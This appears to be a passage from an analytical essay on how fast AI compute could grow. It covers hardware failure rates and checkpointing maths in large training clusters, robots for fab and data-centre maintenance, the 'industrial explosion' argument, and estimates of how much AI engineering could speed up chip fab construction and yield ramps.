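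The rule is only approximate, because some servers are much worse than others. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. In a Meta run on about 32,000 chips, seven servers caused all 37 interruptions from numerical errors. Operators who find and remove such servers lengthen the time between failures for everyone else.

About 78 per cent of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 30.1 per cent of interruptions to faulty chips, including the links between them, and 17.2 per cent to high-bandwidth memory. In the later run on 32,000 chips, the share caused by faults in the chips' computing circuits fell to 7.4 per cent, partly because Meta had become quicker to isolate bad chips. Memory became the largest cause, at 22.9 per cent.

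### How often should a run save its work?

To avoid starting again after each failure, a training run regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume. After a failure, the chips load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work they had done since it was saved. Saving more often leaves less work to repeat but takes more time.

Let $\delta$ be the time that training stands still for each save, $T$ the interval between saves, and $M$ the mean time between failures. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so it costs $T/2$ of repeated work. The share of time lost is therefore roughly

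$$\frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The first term shrinks as the interval grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest when they are equal, at

$$T = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

At that interval the run loses about $\sqrt{2\delta/M}$ of its time. If each save took five minutes and a failure occurred every 3.1 hours (186 minutes), as with Llama 3, the best interval would be $\sqrt{2 \times 5 \times 186}$, or 43 minutes, and even then the run would lose 23 per cent of its time.

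In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed two methods of saving a training run on 16,384 chips at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A standard method stopped training for 13 seconds per save. Their own method, part of a system called ByteRobust, copies the data in the background while the chips keep computing, which cut the pause to 0.02 seconds. The table compares both with a hypothetical five-minute save.

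| Pause for each save | Failure every 3.1 hours | Failure every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | save every 43 minutes, lose 23% | save every 17 minutes, lose 58% |
| 13 seconds | save every 9 minutes, lose 5% | save every 3.6 minutes, lose 12% |
| 0.02 seconds | save every 21 seconds, lose 0.2% | save every 8 seconds, lose 0.5% |

The formula is crude when saving takes a large part of the time between failures, as in the 58 per cent case. With a pause as short as 0.02 seconds, the run can save after every step, as it does with ByteRobust. ByteRobust keeps backup copies in the memory of other servers, so losing one server doesn't destroy the only copy of its data.

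Saving checkpoints takes almost no time, so most of the remaining delay comes from restarting. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that restarting all 100,000 chips takes up to 10 minutes, even after much work to speed it up. The system has to find a replacement server, load the checkpoint, reconnect the chips and get through a slow first step. Reconnecting takes 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes and recovery takes 10, that leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44 per cent of the time.

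Meta addresses this by dividing the run into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a full copy of the model. When a server fails, only its replica stops, and the others continue without it. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3. Meta calculates that this would raise effective training time to 80 per cent, which would be equivalent to adding 80 per cent more chips. Meta found that the interruptions did no significant harm to the finished model, but this is less certain because it tested only 256 chips and extrapolated.

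### What software does and what hands do

ByteRobust checks the servers every few seconds. If a chip stops responding, it halts the run, removes the server, wakes a standby machine and restarts from the last checkpoint. If the cause is unclear, it tests the hardware. When the tests find nothing, it restarts the run in case the fault was temporary. If the run fails again, it undoes recent code changes. As a last resort, it splits the servers into groups and repeats the calculation to find the faulty group.

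Restarting a run quickly matters more than finding the exact cause of a failure. When a run hangs, ByteRobust may remove a group of eight servers even though only one or two are faulty. This leaves six or seven good machines unused for a while, but diagnosing the fault first would leave about 10,000 chips idle. In one case it removed six servers and restarted the run, and stress tests then took several days to find the two with defective chips.

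Restarting a run and repairing the hardware are separate jobs, and only the first is urgent. The best-known figure about Llama 3 is that only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention. Automation handled the rest, and the run spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training. The figure counts interventions in the run rather than repairs, so it would presumably exclude a case where software removed a server and a technician replaced its faulty chip the next day.

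Many faults need no repair. Nvidia's chips report numbered error codes, which indicate whether to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server. For 10 of the 17 failures that Lablup recorded, the code indicated one of these fixes or the chip corrected the error itself. In 19 large ByteDance runs, retrying fixed 23 per cent of failures. If a part is dead or the same fault keeps returning, somebody has to replace the part. Meta takes a server out of use when it fails a health check and doesn't return it until it passes every check, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024).

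Automated recovery has spread quickly. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted runs by hand. By 2025, Wan and colleagues reported up to 97 per cent effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips. Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97 per cent for Meta's run on 32,000 chips. Meta also has a tool that looks for the server responsible when a run hangs. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate faults, it picked the right server 97.8 per cent of the time.

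Lablup's evidence is more modest. Automatic retries eventually succeeded in 4 of 12 cases (33 per cent), compared with 12.5 per cent for manual recovery. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Twelve cases are too few for the exact ratio to be reliable, and retries couldn't fix lasting faults. The same cluster also had a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 servers ran together. Staff from five companies had to combine their data to find the cause.

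Silent data corruption is the hardest fault for software to handle. A damaged chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, and those numbers spread when the chips combine their results. Meta blamed it for six interruptions to Llama 3's training, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70 per cent of cases at ByteDance. Engineers took between several hours and several days to find each of the seven bad servers in Meta's later run. In one case, the only clue was that 32 of 2 trillion parameters had suddenly become enormous.

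Engineers keep a training run working from their screens, so better AI could take over much of this work without robots. More technicians would hardly help a run that already spends 97 per cent of its time on useful training, since even perfect maintenance would add only about 3 per cent. People also stop runs on purpose to change code or data, which accounted for 17 per cent of the interruptions that ByteDance recorded across all its language-model training over three months.

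### If nobody replaced the failed parts

Llama 3's figures give a rough estimate of how fast a cluster would shrink without repairs. Problems with the chips and their memory caused 58.7 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, or about 246 in 54 days. If each had permanently destroyed one chip, the cluster would have lost 1.5 per cent of its chips in that time and about 10 per cent in a year. But software normally removes the whole server, including seven healthy chips, so 56 per cent of the servers would be gone after a year.

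Both figures overestimate chip failures, because resets fix many faults and the same servers fail repeatedly. The seven bad servers in Meta's later run each caused about five interruptions. The table shows how much of the cluster would be left if only one fault in five permanently disabled a server, which is a guess.

| Assumption | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
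| Every fault is permanent and removes a whole server | 82% | 44% | 20% |
| One in five is permanent and removes a whole server | 96% | 85% | 72% |
| One in five is permanent and removes only the faulty chip | 99.5% | 98% | 96% |

The difference between the last two rows depends on software. An operator could keep using a server with seven working chips, perhaps for small experiments. The estimate leaves out broken cables, switches and power supplies, and assumes that chips don't fail more often as they age, so the real loss could be faster.

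The first problem would be a shortage of spare servers. In the one-in-five case, Llama 3's cluster would lose about one server a day. ByteRobust keeps four standby servers for a run on 1,024 servers, which is enough on 99 per cent of days if staff keep replenishing them. Without repairs, four standbys would last less than a week. Engineers or an AI system would then have to rearrange the run to use fewer servers.

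Even so, an automated research loop could continue for some time. If better algorithms keep halving compute requirements every eight months, the rate that Forethought cited, two months of progress would make up for losing 15 per cent of the chips. The loss would also be small compared with the growth of OpenAI's fleet, whose power draw roughly tripled each year in 2024 and 2025, although that growth depends on people to install the new chips.

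### Faults that stop a whole site

The slow decline in that estimate assumes that power and cooling keep working. An electrical or cooling failure can take out a whole building, whereas a failed chip takes out one server. Tom's Hardware reports that winter weather in early 2026 disrupted the liquid cooling at Abilene and forced several buildings offline for days. If the pumps stopped, a rack drawing 120 kilowatts would heat 100 litres of standing water by about 17°C a minute, so its chips would have to shut down almost at once.

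Power failures were the main cause of the latest serious incident for 56 per cent of the 85 operators who answered that question in the 2026 Uptime survey. Operators install spare power equipment to protect themselves. 44 per cent of operators mostly install two complete sets, and another 40 per cent install one more unit than they need.

Spare equipment keeps a data centre running only if staff repair the first failure before a second one happens. A hypothetical site needs ten cooling pumps and has eleven, each of which fails on average every five years. Without repairs, the first pump would fail after about five months and the second about six months later, leaving the site short of cooling in less than a year. If staff repaired each pump within two days, the site would run short of cooling only about once in 40 years. A larger crew that repaired pumps in one day would make that about once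 in 80 years, but would add almost nothing to the computing the site delivers.

AI training also wears this equipment out. When thousands of chips pause together to save a checkpoint or exchange results, and then restart, their power use can jump by tens of megawatts. Meta observed such swings while training Llama 3. Fortune (2026) reports that the swings are damaging equipment, and quotes a person involved in financing data centres who says some sites run only about 80 per cent of the time. The figure comes from one anonymous source and may describe only the worst sites. If it is right, those sites lose about 20 per cent of their computing time in a year, whereas in the one-in-five case above, a cluster with no server repairs at all would lose an average of about 8 per cent over its first year.

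AI could help prevent some of these stoppages. Of the operators who had suffered a serious outage, 89 per cent told Donnellan and colleagues that better management, processes or configuration could have avoided it. In the same survey, 71 per cent would trust a suitably trained AI system to analyse sensor data and 65 per cent would let it help with predictive maintenance, but only 16 per cent would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment. Operators may trust such systems more as they gain experience with them. But even an AI system with full control of a site would need a person or a robot to replace a burnt-out breaker or seal a leaking pipe.

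## Could robots do the physical work?

Robots already do much of the physical work in fabs and data centres, wherever the same movement repeats. In fabs, they carry wafers and load them into tools. In data centres, machines called autoloaders have long moved backup tapes, according to Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. An autoloader can be simple because every cartridge has the same shape and sits in a known slot. Repair, installation and construction are much less regular, and people still do nearly all of that work.

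### Why repair is harder than handling

To replace a network cable, a technician pushes other cables aside, presses a latch she may not be able to see, and feels the plug come free. A robot has to do the same without snagging neighbouring cables, any of which may be carrying data for a training run.

Robots in a fab would also have to work in cramped spaces under the production floor, where many of the pumps and pipes that serve the tools are located. Inside a tool, a robot may have to reach past fixed parts to lift out a worn one. It has to stay clean, even though its moving joints shed particles.

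Above all, the robot must almost never make a mistake. If servicing a chamber takes 40 movements, a robot that gets each one right 99 per cent of the time would finish only 67 per cent of services without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it would finish 96 per cent. An error that the robot notices may do little harm, since it can stop and call a technician. But if it mistakes one seal for a similar one and closes the chamber, the tool may leak, spoil wafers and damage itself before anyone finds the cause.

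A failed repair does less harm in a data centre, because software has usually moved the training run off the faulty server before anybody touches it. The server only stays idle for longer. Pulling out the wrong cable is worse, because it could interrupt a run on thousands of chips.

### Robots in fabs

In December 2024 Lam Research, which makes etching tools, introduced a maintenance robot called Dextro. It has an arm on a mobile base, with interchangeable attachments for three tasks, including cleaning etching chambers and replacing worn parts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*, it installs those parts more than twice as accurately as people do by hand. Such accuracy might have prevented the badly fitted ring in the hypothetical particle investigation.

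A human operator controls Dextro (Price, 2024, *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*). At launch, it could service only two series of Lam's own etching tools (Oitzman, 2024, *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*). A fab has hundreds of tools from many makers, so a robot this limited leaves most of the maintenance to people.

Inspection robots are more independent. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries uses Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that two Spots in Singapore have completed more than 90,000 inspections since April, with a mission success rate of 99 per cent. They patrol the spaces under the production floor, and GlobalFoundries moved 875 routine inspections to them in two weeks, according to International Business Times Australia's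 *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal*. At its Vermont fab, the company chose Spot because fitting sensors to every piece of equipment would have cost too much, according to a Boston Dynamics case study. A failed mission does little harm, because the robot only looks at things and can walk the route again. A technician still has to repair any faults it finds, such as an overheating pump.

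Humanoid robots have done less. GlobalFoundries will start testing Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, in early 2027, and the two companies have yet to work out which tasks suit it. By January 2026, Boston Dynamics had committed all of that year's Atlas robots to a Hyundai robotics centre and Google DeepMind (Boston Dynamics, 2026).

STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, plans to deploy more than 100 humanoids over the next few years and has shown a video of one loading a wafer carrier into a tool. Modern fabs load carriers with purpose-built equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. The humanoids are a way to automate older fabs without rebuilding them, so they would add little to a factory that makes AI processors.

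### Robots in data centres and electronics factories

Most public information about Meta's robots comes from a single WIRED report, for which current and former employees spoke anonymously. The robots already in service are simple. According to the technology site tbreak, a self-driving tug moves heavy server racks and a wheeled robot tracks inventory. Meta is also testing the inventory robot for inspections, but its camera can't tell red indicator lights from green ones. *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026) also describes a finger-like device that presses a power button when a remote operator triggers it.

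Meta is testing more ambitious machines too. One robot arm switches servers off and on, another robot replaces network cables, and a trial of machines from the start-up Watney Robotics began in Altoona, Iowa, in June 2026. People supervise the delicate work. One technician guesses that the robots might do up to 80 per cent of the work for some workers if the trials succeed. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* gives that figure in its headline as the share of the human workload that the robots could replace. Bai reports that in earlier trials elsewhere in the industry, robots sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple operations.

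Microsoft has demonstrated a partial solution to the cable problem in research. One arm moves the cables aside, and a second inserts a transceiver into the cleared port. Patrol robots are already in use. Jacobs reports in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* that the data-centre company Novva uses a team of Spot robot dogs at its largest site, in Utah, to check equipment and alert staff to overheating. A rival manufacturer told Jacobs's source that its robots help human guards rather than replace them.

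Assembling an AI server means seating heavy boards, plugging in cables and connecting cooling pipes. A wheeled humanoid robot tested at Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, did the easier job of moving containers for human workers. According to Siemens (2026), it worked autonomously for more than eight hours, moved 60 containers an hour and succeeded in more than 90 per cent of its attempts to pick up and place one. A failure rate of several per cent may be acceptable for moving containers, but it would be far too high for assembling a server with dozens of connections.

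In construction, robots do heavy, repetitive work. eWeek's *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* describes ten autonomous machines driving nearly 1,000 steel piles a day at a solar site in Louisiana. The site will help power Hyperion, a data centre that Meta expects to create 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones. The machines work inside marked-off areas on open ground. The work of electricians and pipefitters inside half-finished buildings is less predictable, and a shortage of these workers has delayed American fabs.

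### The industrial explosion

None of these robots could run a fab or a data centre without people. But AI that could do all human cognitive work might also control robots far better than today's software does. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the growth that could follow. It would begin with AI directing human workers, which Forethought argues could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories, until industry could copy itself about once a year. The final stage Forethought describes, manufacturing with nanotechnology, is much more speculative.

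AI-directed human labour could start soonest because it needs no new robots. An AI could watch through a headset camera, show a new technician which bolts to loosen, and warn him that a ring is sitting too high. This might replace much of the training that new fab workers need, and it would help most at new sites with few experienced staff. But it could hardly multiply an existing fab's output by ten, because better instructions don't make a lithography machine print faster. Most of a tenfold increase would have to come from new factories and tools, which the people following the AI's instructions would first have to build.

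*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues in detail that robots could do the physical work. An AI that could do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control that robots need. Binder argues that the hardware is good enough, because people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Robots would not have to imitate people, since designers could change products and tools to suit machines. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

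To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. Binder replaces human labour with robots and chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they put their output into new capacity. New factories now need people to staff them, but if factories could make robots to do that work, Binder calculates that output could double about every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. In an interview with Forethought, Binder argues that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

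Growth would be slower at the start, because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four.

The tables are less informative about AI chips than about industry as a whole, because even a division into 402 industries is too coarse to show a bottleneck at one company. For example, the industry that makes chip tools could have plenty of steel, motors and robots while ASML was short of lenses.

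Binder also considers what happens if some tasks can't be automated. If people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. This works only if those workers can learn the remaining task. A former warehouse worker could not diagnose an etching tool without years of experience or an AI giving directions, so in a fab Binder's argument may depend on AI-directed labour working well.

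### How fast can robot production double?

Production of some kinds of robots is already more than doubling each year, a rate that sounds implausible for heavy industry. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated recent output and its growth for Epoch AI.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
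| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |

The humanoid trend is a poor guide to the future. It starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because humanoids can't yet do much useful work. The slow growth of robot arms, a mature product, is also a poor guide, because factories buy them for jobs that current software can handle, and better AI would increase the number of those jobs.

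Denain and Rivière therefore suppose that demand for capable robots surges at the end of 2027, and ask how fast manufacturers could respond. A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries, although an American car plant could be converted in six to ten months. The scarcest components would be precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into enough force to move a limb. Current production would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used these gears.

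Denain and Rivière think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They start from about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, so the lower range implies a doubling every 9 to 12 months and the higher range one every 6 to 8 months. These estimates assume that people run the factories, and mostly leave out robots building robots, which would shorten the doubling time later on. Robot production could therefore plausibly double every year for a while. This doesn't show that fabs and power stations could keep up, because they take longer to build.

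Fabs and data centres would need only a small share of these robots. McKinsey estimates that the US chip industry will need 73,000 additional technicians by 2030, and an estimated 23,000 people hold permanent US data-centre jobs, for a total of 96,000. At one robot per job, if the world made 1.5 million humanoids a year, it would produce enough for both in under a month. Other industries would compete for the robots, but companies that own such expensive equipment could outbid most of them. The main obstacle is making a robot that can do the work reliably.

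### A fab engineer's objections

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States expects even capable humanoids to add little to the growth of chip production. The engineer argues that leading-edge fabs are already automated apart from maintenance and repair, and that their purpose-built machines are cleaner and more reliable than a humanoid would be. This is a good reason not to use humanoids to carry wafers, and it suggests that robots would do little for a fab that already has enough technicians. But the existing automation does not construct new fabs or install the hundreds of tools each one needs.

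The engineer also expects chipmakers to require at least months of testing before they trust a robot with expensive equipment. This is probably right, but a few months is short compared with the years it takes to build a fab. Once a robot has passed testing on one model of tool, the company can copy its software to other robots.

Testing could take much longer if each tool needs its own procedure. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*, Samsung set up a permanent team on 1 September 2026 to develop robots for its fabs. Maintenance is likely to come first. The work is at an early stage, and Samsung has to standardise parts and procedures, which differ from tool to tool, before it can use the robots. Toolmakers could help by designing new tools for robots to service, but fabs would still have to maintain their existing tools.

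The engineer also thinks training people is quicker than building millions of robots. Entry-level courses can take eight to ten weeks, and a full technician qualification about two years. This objection is convincing for the next few years, especially because no robot can yet do a technician's whole job. It is weaker if the industry has to grow many times over. The SEMI Foundation puts Taiwan's chip workforce at 146,000, so ten times as many would be about 1.5 million people, more than a tenth of all workers in Taiwan. Shorter courses would not increase the number of people available to train, and in an industrial explosion every other industry would be trying to hire the same workers.

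## How fast could chip production grow if AI did the engineering?

Even with unlimited technicians, the chip industry couldn't open a new fab quickly. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to full production, with "no shortcuts", according to the chip-industry website SemiWiki. Suppose AI did all the office work, including designing the building, planning the construction, tuning the tools and tracking down defects, faster than any human team and at almost no cost. That would remove the time spent on thinking and planning from those three to five years, but crews would still have to pour concrete, assemble machines and wait for wafers.

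### Permits and construction

A chipmaker first has to decide to build another fab, which costs $10 billion to $25 billion. TSMC talks to customers about their needs at least two to three years ahead, according to an earnings call transcript on SemiWiki. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, says careless investment would be a disaster for the company, Tom's Hardware reports. AI could improve demand forecasts, but TSMC still couldn't be certain that customers would want the chips in 2030.

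The company then needs permits. AI could draft the applications, check the design against the rules and answer an official's questions within the hour, but it couldn't shorten a legally fixed period for public comment. Still, permits need not delay a company that applies early. TSMC, for example, was applying for a permit for its fourth Arizona fab while its third was under construction, according to Focus Taiwan, the English-language service of Taiwan's national news agency.

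During construction, AI could notice on a drawing that two pipes cross, or reschedule a month's work when a delivery is late. The Samsung engineer from the previous section points out that some delays are physical. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, bad weather stops work, and crews can't install tools until the structure is finished. But a month of curing is a small part of the two or three years construction takes, and crews can work elsewhere on the site in the meantime.

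TSMC's own projects suggest that much of the time it takes to open a fab isn't due to physical limits. It started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and began commercial production there in the fourth quarter of 2024. It started building its first fab in Japan in 2022 but began production there at about the same time. The Japanese fab makes older kinds of chip, which explains some of the difference. But physical processes such as concrete curing take about as long in both countries, so labour, permits and organisation probably explain much of the rest. Better planning could reduce some of those delays.

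### Ordering and installing EUV machines

A leading-edge fab also needs EUV machines, which cost roughly $300 million each. ASML (2026) expects to have capacity for about 65 machines of the standard type, called low-NA, in 2026. It plans to raise that by 30 per cent in 2027, to about 85, and is looking into another 30 per cent increase for 2028, to about 110.

The engineer estimates that a machine arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including setup in the fab. A chipmaker can order machines while it is still building the fab, so they needn't delay the fab if ASML has room in its schedule. ASML currently has little room. It expects demand to exceed its planned output in 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to order for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

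AI could help ASML redesign parts to be easier to make, diagnose faults during final testing and give earlier warning of late components. But ASML buys its mirrors and lasers from specialised suppliers, which would have to add workshops, equipment and trained staff before ASML could assemble many more lithography machines.

ASML can still grow quickly when customers commit to buying. It shipped 44 low-NA machines in 2025, so reaching 65 would be a 48 per cent increase in one year. The Samsung engineer says that output above 200 machines within two years would be a reason to abandon the view that AI can't speed up chip production much. ASML's existing plan would take it a little over halfway to 200 by 2028.

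The world's chip capacity depends on all the machines in use, so a 30 per cent rise in ASML's output doesn't raise it by 30 per cent. If fabs had 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026, a round number chosen for illustration, ASML's 65 new ones would raise the total by 22 per cent. Another 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 would raise it by 23 and then 24 per cent. To keep the total growing at 22 per cent a year, ASML would have to raise its output by 22 per cent every year. Chip capacity would probably grow more slowly than the number of machines, since newer chips tend to need more EUV steps per wafer.

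More EUV machines would also be of little use to a fab that was short of other tools. Most layers of an advanced chip don't need EUV, and fabs print the finer of these layers with an older technology, immersion lithography. ASML can make about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and plans to expand that output by the same percentages. If AI doubled the output of EUV machines alone, a shortage of some other tool would soon limit chip production.

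AI might invent a way to print chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, but the method would probably take years to reach the factory. Even new versions of EUV take years to adopt. ASML's newest system, called High-NA, prints finer patterns than standard EUV. Intel received the first one in late 2023 and has since exposed more than a million wafers on these systems, but it doesn't plan to start using them for its next process until 2028. TSMC plans to wait until 2030 or 2031. A new method that AI designed next year would have to go through similar trials, and it would also need a supply chain.

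### Qualifying the tools

AI could choose the settings for each run of test wafers on a new tool and analyse the results immediately, so it might need fewer runs to qualify the tool. It could also work on hundreds of tools at the same time, whereas a human team has to work on them one after another.

Some faults appear only after a tool has run for a while. A valve may work for two weeks and then begin to stick. The Samsung engineer says fabs run new equipment for weeks or months to catch these faults. AI could look for early signs of wear in the sensor data, but the tool would still have to run long enough for the wear to begin. This delay matters less if fabs test most of the tools at the same time.

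### Raising yield

To raise the yield of a new fab, engineers run wafers, look for what ruined the chips, change the process and run more wafers. According to the Samsung engineer, this has historically taken leading-edge fabs one to two years.

Each round takes a long time because a wafer spends about three months in the fab. In a simplified example, a fab needs four rounds, one after another. Each takes three months to process the wafers and six weeks to analyze the results and prepare the next round, so the ramp takes 18 months. An AI that did the analysis and preparation instantly would cut the ramp to 12 months, or to nine if its better guesses also eliminated a round. Real fabs do many shorter rounds, because they inspect wafers partway through and send some through only the steps in question. This gives AI more chances to eliminate a round, but each one eliminated saves less time.

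A perfect simulation would remove most of the rounds. The engineer doubts that AI could build one, because a change at step 50 may cause defects at step 350, and some faults appear only when the fab is running a thousand wafers a day. The engineer's other reason, quantum effects in very small transistors, is weaker, since chip designers' simulations already include the main ones. A simulation is much less likely to include a contaminant that nobody knows about, or a ring that a technician has fitted a fraction of a millimetre too high. AI could learn about such faults only from real wafers.

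Wafers spend much of their three months in the fab queuing for busy tools. Better scheduling could shorten the queues, and a fab can already let urgent test wafers skip them. Shorter queues would speed up learning in a new fab but would add little to the output of a mature one. For example, a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one has 150,000 in progress. If each took two months, the fab would have 100,000 in progress but would still finish 50,000 a month.

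### More chips from existing fabs

Engineering can raise output sooner in fabs that are already running. ASML's next EUV model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. If a chip design needed 20 EUV exposures per wafer, one new machine running nonstop could handle about 1,080 more wafers a month than the current model, provided the fab's other tools could keep up. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use, and these add capacity faster than new machines do.

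ASML says its partnership with the French AI company Mistral will let it use AI across its products to make its machines more productive and raise customers' yields, according to the electronics trade publication I-Connect007. ASML gave no measured gain.

TSMC is converting tools in Taiwan from its 5-nanometre process to its newer 3-nanometre process, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. This avoids the wait for a new building but reduces 5-nanometre capacity. New 3-nanometre fabs will follow in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half and in Japan in 2028. Companies have therefore already planned, and mostly started building, the fabs that will open in the next two years. AI that arrived now could still help ramp up their production, but it would be too late to make construction start earlier.

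### The Samsung engineer's estimate

The Samsung engineer, who has spent more than three years building and deploying AI in fabs, estimates that chip capacity would grow 20 to 30 per cent faster over the next two to three years if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed. Growth in leading-edge capacity would rise from 14 per cent a year to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent, and growth in capacity for chips of all kinds would rise from 7 per cent to between 8.4 and 9.1 per cent. The engineer thinks these ranges would hold even if capable humanoid robots arrived at the same time.

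| Growth in leading-edge capacity | Increase after 2 years | Increase after 3 years | Time to double if it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% a year | 30% | 48% | 5.3 years |
| 16.8% a year | 36% | 59% | 4.5 years |
| 18.2% a year | 40% | 65% | 4.1 years |

After three years, leading-edge capacity would be 59 to 65 per cent higher than at the start, compared with 48 per cent without the AI. The world would therefore have 8 to 11 per cent more capacity than it otherwise would.

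The engineer is 70 to 80 per cent confident about which delays AI could and couldn't shorten. But the engineer calls the growth figure of 20 to 30 per cent "ultimately a guess" and doesn't show how to calculate it from the individual delays.

One can check whether the guess is reasonable by asking how much earlier fabs would have to open. If planned capacity grows by 14 per cent a year and every fab opens $t$ years early, capacity at any date is $1.14^t$ times what it would have been. For the engineer's lower figure,

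$$1.14^{t} = \frac{1.168^3}{1.14^3} = 1.076$$

which gives a $t$ of 0.56 years, or about seven months. The higher figure gives ten months. In the simplified example above, instant analysis alone saved six months of the ramp and a better guess saved three more. Seven to ten months is therefore a believable saving on a process that takes three to five years, at least for fabs that start their ramp after the AI arrives.

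The faster growth might not last. By the same calculation, opening every fab ten months early raises capacity once, by about 11 per cent, and then growth returns to 14 per cent. Growth would stay at 18 per cent only if AI kept shortening the process or companies built more fabs.

The 14 per cent comes from a 2025 forecast by SEMI, which expected capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below to grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. Since then, TSMC has raised its capital spending by about a third, from around $40 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026, and ASML has announced its expansion. So 14 per cent was not a physical limit. If AI companies' revenues pay for more fabs, capacity could grow faster than the engineer's 18 per cent even if AI contributed nothing to the engineering.

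### What labour's share of costs shows

Another way to judge how much AI could help is to look at labour's share of chipmakers' costs. In an online discussion, one participant claimed that hardware is a bottleneck mostly because people are needed throughout the chip supply chain. Another replied that labour makes up only 20 to 30 per cent of the cost of a modern fab, a figure attributed to McKinsey, and so couldn't be a key bottleneck. A third objected that an input's share of costs doesn't show whether it limits growth.

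The objection uses a standard formula in which output $Y$ depends on labour $L$ and machines $K$:

$$Y = L^{\theta}K^{1-\theta}$$

If the company pays each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, labour's share of costs stays at $\theta$ however scarce labour becomes. For example, if $\theta$ is 0.25 and the number of machines grows tenfold while the workforce stays the same, output grows only 5.6-fold, and labour still accounts for a quarter of costs.

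Growth eventually stops altogether, because machines wear out. Suppose the company reinvests a share $i$ of its output and a fraction $\delta$ of its machines wears out each year. The number of machines stops rising when reinvestment only just replaces the worn-out ones, so that $iY = \delta K$. At that point

$$Y = \left(\frac{i}{\delta}\right)^{3} L$$

and output can rise further only if the workforce does, or if the company reinvests more or its machines last longer. Doubling the workforce would eventually double output, even though labour never accounted for more than 25 per cent of costs.

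The objection is right, and the participant who had cited the cost share accepted it. But it doesn't establish that labour limits chip production now. In this formula, 1 per cent more labour immediately adds only 0.25 per cent to output, so the cost share measures the short-term gain. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. With a lower elasticity, a scarce input takes a growing share of costs as its price rises, so a labour share that climbed well above 30 per cent would suggest that labour was becoming a bottleneck.

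Also, the claim was about the whole supply chain, whereas 20 to 30 per cent is labour's share of a fab's costs. A fab counts an EUV machine as equipment, but much of the machine's price goes to wages at ASML and its suppliers.

The share that goes to engineers is more useful for estimating the effect of AI. Suppose that share is 10 per cent and AI supplies ten times as much engineering to an existing fab. If the elasticity of substitution between engineering and other inputs is 1, output would rise by 26 per cent. If it is 0.5, output would rise by 10 per cent, and no amount of engineering could raise it by more than 11 per cent. The gain would probably be closer to 10 per cent in a fab whose lithography machines already run all day. A new fab with poor yields has more to gain from extra engineering.

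### Better chips instead of more chips

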